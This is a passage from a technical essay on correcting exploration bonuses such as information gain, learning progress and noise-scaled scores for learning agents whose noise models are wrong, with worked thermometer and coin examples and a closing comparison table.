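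Another limit is that a smaller power only slows the false gain from a fair coin. A power of 0.1 shrinks each step in the log odds from 2 bits to 0.2. The average total gain over 10,000 flips drops from 79 bits to about 7, but it still grows with the square root of the number of flips and reaches 79 bits after a million. SafeBayes can't choose a power reliably here because both hypotheses predict a fair coin equally badly, so every power has the same average score and the choice depends on chance.

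SafeBayes can reduce information gain even when the model is right. In the ridge experiments, with coefficients drawn from the prior, it usually chose a power of 1/2 or 1/4. The loss in prediction was small, but at a power of 1/4 the realised gain after 100 readings is about a quarter of what it should be. The algorithm also has to go through the data again for every candidate power, which takes a lot of computation for an agent whose data keep growing.

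White and colleagues object that generalised posteriors of this kind still narrow as data accumulate, so they can concentrate on a wrong model and predict poorly. They favour methods that train the averaged prediction to cover the data. But an information-gain bonus for exploration fades because the posterior narrows. If a method keeps the posterior wide to make up for a wrong model, the bonus could level off above zero, so a method that improves prediction may make exploration worse.

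### Paying for progress

A learning-progress bonus avoids the noise model altogether by rewarding a drop in prediction error. Hou and colleagues use two networks. The first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The second is trained on the errors of the first network's previous version, and predicts how large the error of that version would be on average:

bonus = predicted log error of the previous version − log error of the current version

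The log error is the logarithm of the mean squared error. Noise raises both terms by the same amount, so it cancels on average. For the thermometer, the average log squared error after n readings is ln V + ln(1 + 1/n) plus a constant, where V is the noise variance. If the model updates after every reading, the average bonus at n = 100 is

ln(1 + 1/100) − ln(1 + 1/101) = 0.000098

The result is the same for any V. It falls roughly as 1/n², faster than information gain.

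The total bonus for progress is also limited under many kinds of wrong model. If the agent collects the bonus once after each update, the current error in one term becomes the previous error in the next, so the total is the first log error minus the last. Noise keeps the average error from falling to zero, which bounds the total even if the agent's beliefs keep shifting or its step size is constant. Without noise, the log error has no lower limit, and each halving of the error adds another 1.39 to the total.

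Hou and colleagues support the method with a theorem that links the bonus to information gain. The theorem assumes independent Gaussian noise with a fixed variance, so it doesn't cover heteroskedastic noise, where a guarantee would be most useful. They acknowledge that robustness beyond this assumption is hard to analyse. The theorem also shows only that the bonus is at least the information gain divided by a constant, so the bonus could still be too large relative to the gain. The argument for cancelling noise comes more from the formula and the experiments than from the theorem.

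The main drawback is a weak signal. For one Gaussian quantity, the log squared error fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2.2, which almost completely hides an average signal of 0.000098. An image with 160 by 120 pixels and three colours has 57,600 values. If their noise were independent, the fluctuation would fall to about 0.006, still 60 times the signal. Slow learning is therefore easy to miss, and a network that is temporarily stuck gets no reward in a place where it could later improve.

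### Dividing by the noise

Other methods keep the noise estimate but use it to decide where a sample is worth taking. In *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, Kirschner and Krause (2018) study an agent that repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards. They give each action a low-noise and a high-noise version with the same average reward. Two standard methods, Thompson sampling and choosing the action with the highest plausible reward, don't distinguish between the versions because their choice depends on the possible average reward and not on the noise in the next sample.

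Information-directed sampling divides the squared regret by the information gain, where regret is how far the action's reward is expected to fall short of the best one. The agent prefers the lowest ratio. For Gaussian noise, the gain is measured as

ln( 1 + posterior variance / noise variance )

Suppose two actions each have a posterior variance of 0.1. The clean action has a noise variance of 1 and a regret of 0.5, and the noisy action has a noise variance of 25 and a regret of 0.2. Their ratios of squared regret to information gain are 0.25/0.0953 = 2.6 and 0.04/0.0040 = 10, so the agent chooses the clean action despite its higher regret. If the agent's model sets both noise variances to 1, the noisy action's ratio falls to 0.42 and the agent chooses it instead.

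The method therefore depends on the noise levels. In Kirschner and Krause's work, the agent can be told these levels, observe them or estimate them. Their main condition on the noise is an upper limit for each action, so their guarantee still holds if the agent overestimates the noise, though it can miss opportunities to learn. The agent doesn't know its true regret either, so it uses a cautious upper limit.

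Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OVD-Explorer*, apply a related idea to robots and other systems with continuous actions. Their agent compares an optimistic estimate of an action's value with a cautious distribution of its returns. In the Gaussian version, evaluated at the average optimistic value, the score becomes

Φ( 2β × epistemic standard deviation / aleatoric standard deviation )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve and β sets the degree of optimism. With β = 1 and an epistemic standard deviation of 0.5, the score is 0.84 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.58 if it has one of 5.

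Dividing by the noise makes the floor on ensemble disagreement less harmful but doesn't remove it. With a constant step size of 0.1, the variance of the lasting disagreement is proportional to the noise variance, so the ratio of their standard deviations is 0.23 in every well-visited state. These states all keep a score of 0.68, so the noisy one no longer stands out. But their scores should have fallen to 0.5, and the excess makes new places stand out less.

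### Overstating the noise on purpose

A designer who doesn't trust the noise estimate can deliberately set it too high. With Gaussian noise and a fixed variance, this has the same effect on the posterior as choosing a lower power in advance. Overestimating the noise also protected the regression agent described earlier.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) reports a related benefit for agents that choose their own data. Active learning bias is the error that arises when an agent's choices give it an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the agent that fits a straight line to y = x² between −1 and 1 chooses its own readings. Expected information gain is always highest at one of the ends, because the agent is least certain of the line's height there. Readings at both ends average 1, so the agent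 settles on a flat line at y = 1. Its average squared error over the whole range is 0.533, six times the 0.089 it would get from evenly spread readings.

In their simulations, agents that assumed more noise suffered less from this bias, both in linear regression and in a simulated experiment on people's preferences. The assumed noise affects how quickly data outweigh the prior, which in turn affects which readings the agent chooses. The benefit has more to do with errors in the assumed curve than with errors in the assumed noise, so the result only indirectly supports overstating noise in an exploration bonus.

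An agent that overstates the noise variance can stop before it has learned what it could. Suppose an agent moves on when its average realised gain drops below 0.005 nats. With the correct noise variance and a flat prior, it takes 100 thermometer readings. If it overstates the variance 25-fold, it takes only nine, and its standard error is 3.3 times as large.

An informative prior can make this worse. If the prior and the noise both have a variance of 1, the expected information gain from the first reading is 0.347 nats. If the agent's estimate of the noise variance is 100, it calculates a gain of only 0.00498 nats and, with the same threshold, never takes a reading. With a bonus based on the posterior variance, the agent instead explores for too long, because overstated noise keeps that variance high.

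Leaving too early is harder to detect than staying too long, because an agent that leaves stops collecting the data that could reveal its mistake. Liu and colleagues warn that avoiding all noisy areas leads to too little exploration. Requiring a minimum number of visits before the agent trusts its noise estimate would reduce the risk. With thirty readings, for instance, the typical error of a variance estimate falls to about 26%.

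### Limits that ignore the model

If no model can be trusted, the designer can limit the bonus directly. Capping the bonus per visit does little if the bonus has a floor, since a floor of 0.053 nats fits under any cap that still allows useful exploration. Capping the total bonus for each quantity works better. With a total cap of 10 nats, the false source yields no bonus after 189 visits. A correct thermometer model with a prior standard deviation of 10 degrees and a noise variance of 1 would need about 4.9 million readings to reach the same cap, so it would lose almost none of its bonus.

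A budget works only if the agent recognises that it is still measuring the same thing. If random pixels make every visit look new, a budget based on appearances never runs out. Budgets tied to a location or an action are safer, but they may stop an agent too early when it has several things to learn in one place.

The designer can also reduce the weight on the bonus over time. Suppose the weight starts at 10 and halves every 10,000 steps. The floor of 0.053 nats adds a bonus of 0.53 at first, which falls below a task reward of 0.1 after about 24,000 steps, so the agent returns to its task whatever caused the floor. But if a door opens after 100,000 steps, the first reading in the new room gains 2.31 nats and adds a bonus of only 0.023, so the agent will ignore the room. This schedule limits wasted time but doesn't make the gain more accurate, and it is a poor choice where the world changes.

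### Informative experiments that make an agent worse off

Correcting the size of the bonus is not enough if the agent still learns the wrong thing from its observations. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that with a wrong model or a poor approximation of the posterior, the experiments ranked as most informative can make the agent confident in a biased answer.

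Suppose the agent that had to choose between two thermometers reads the noisier one. The agent's posterior variance is 0.1, and it assumes a noise variance of 1 when the actual value is 25.

1. It moves its estimate by 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%, of the distance to the reading.
2. It calculates that its variance has fallen from 0.1 to 0.091.
3. Its actual average squared error is 0.909² × 0.1 + 0.091² × 25, which is 0.289.

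The error has almost tripled. The agent expected to gain 0.048 nats but records an average realised gain of 1.04 nats. The update is worth −1.04 nats when scored under the correct posterior, as in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*. The average of that score before the experiment is called expected generalised information gain.

Callahan and Catanach also show that misspecification breaks a basic rule for comparing experiments. If adding noise to the results of one experiment reproduces another, the cleaner experiment should never be less useful. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that, for an agent with a fixed rule for turning beliefs into decisions, more information never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of the posterior. This means that the loss at the average of two beliefs is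 never lower than the average of their losses. An ideal Bayesian decision rule satisfies this condition, but other rules may not.

Callahan and Catanach replace the broken rule with weaker requirements, which the generalised gain satisfies. However, to compute that gain, the agent needs a better model to serve as the standard of truth, and if it had one, it could use that model in place of its own.

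Two other proposals do not require the designer to specify the true model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) chooses the experiment with the best worst-case gain over all processes within a set distance of the assumed model. The designer has to choose that distance, and it must be limited. Otherwise the set would include a process whose outcomes do not depend on the parameter, and every experiment would have a worst-case gain of zero. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the log-likelihood with a more robust loss and derives a matching version of expected gain. It can perform as well as the standard method when the model is right and tends to do better when it is wrong, but the designer must choose the loss and its scale.

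Learning the noise adds another difficulty, because the noise level is a nuisance parameter, something the agent must estimate in order to learn something else. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) shows that a wrong prior over such parameters can move the agent's beliefs about its real target away from the truth. For example, a room may be 1 degree warmer than the agent's initial guess while the thermometer reads 5 degrees too high. The agent's prior has a standard deviation of 10 degrees for the room's temperature and only 1 degree for the thermometer's offset. If the noise variance is 1 and the first reading is 6 degrees above the agent's guess, the agent raises its estimate by 5.9 degrees, which increases its error from 1 degree to almost 5.

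Dipping the thermometer in water of known temperature would reveal the offset. But until the agent has taken a reading in the room, this test gives no information about the room's temperature, so an agent that plans one step ahead and values only that information will skip it. If the agent also values information about the offset, it spends some of its limited time learning something it doesn't ultimately care about. The paper proves that in some cases the bias is so severe that no finite amount of data helps. An agent estimating a noise variance must also decide how many readings to use for that.

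The table sets the corrections against the failures described in earlier sections.

| Correction | Bonus too large but fading | Beliefs that never settle | Bonus floor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a variance for each state | Cures it | Cures the regression example, not the coin | Can remove false drift, but not the die's floor or the ensemble's | Poor estimates in new places |
| Subtract the learned variance from the error | Avoids it | Fades on average | Fades if the two settings match | Can label ignorance as noise |
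| Raise the likelihood to a power below 1 | Cures it at a power of 1/R | SafeBayes helps in regression, but not with the coin | Does not remove it | One power rarely suits every state |
| Reward learning progress | Avoids it | Limits the total where there is noise | Removes it on average | Weak signal, and no reward while learning stalls |
| Divide by the noise | Only with good noise estimates | Does not cure it | Can make the ensemble's floor equal everywhere | Depends on the noise model |
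| Assume extra noise | Reduces it | Helps in regression | May lower it, but does not remove it | Stops too early |
| Budget or decay the bonus | Limits the waste | Limits the waste | Ends the payments | Can miss late discoveries |
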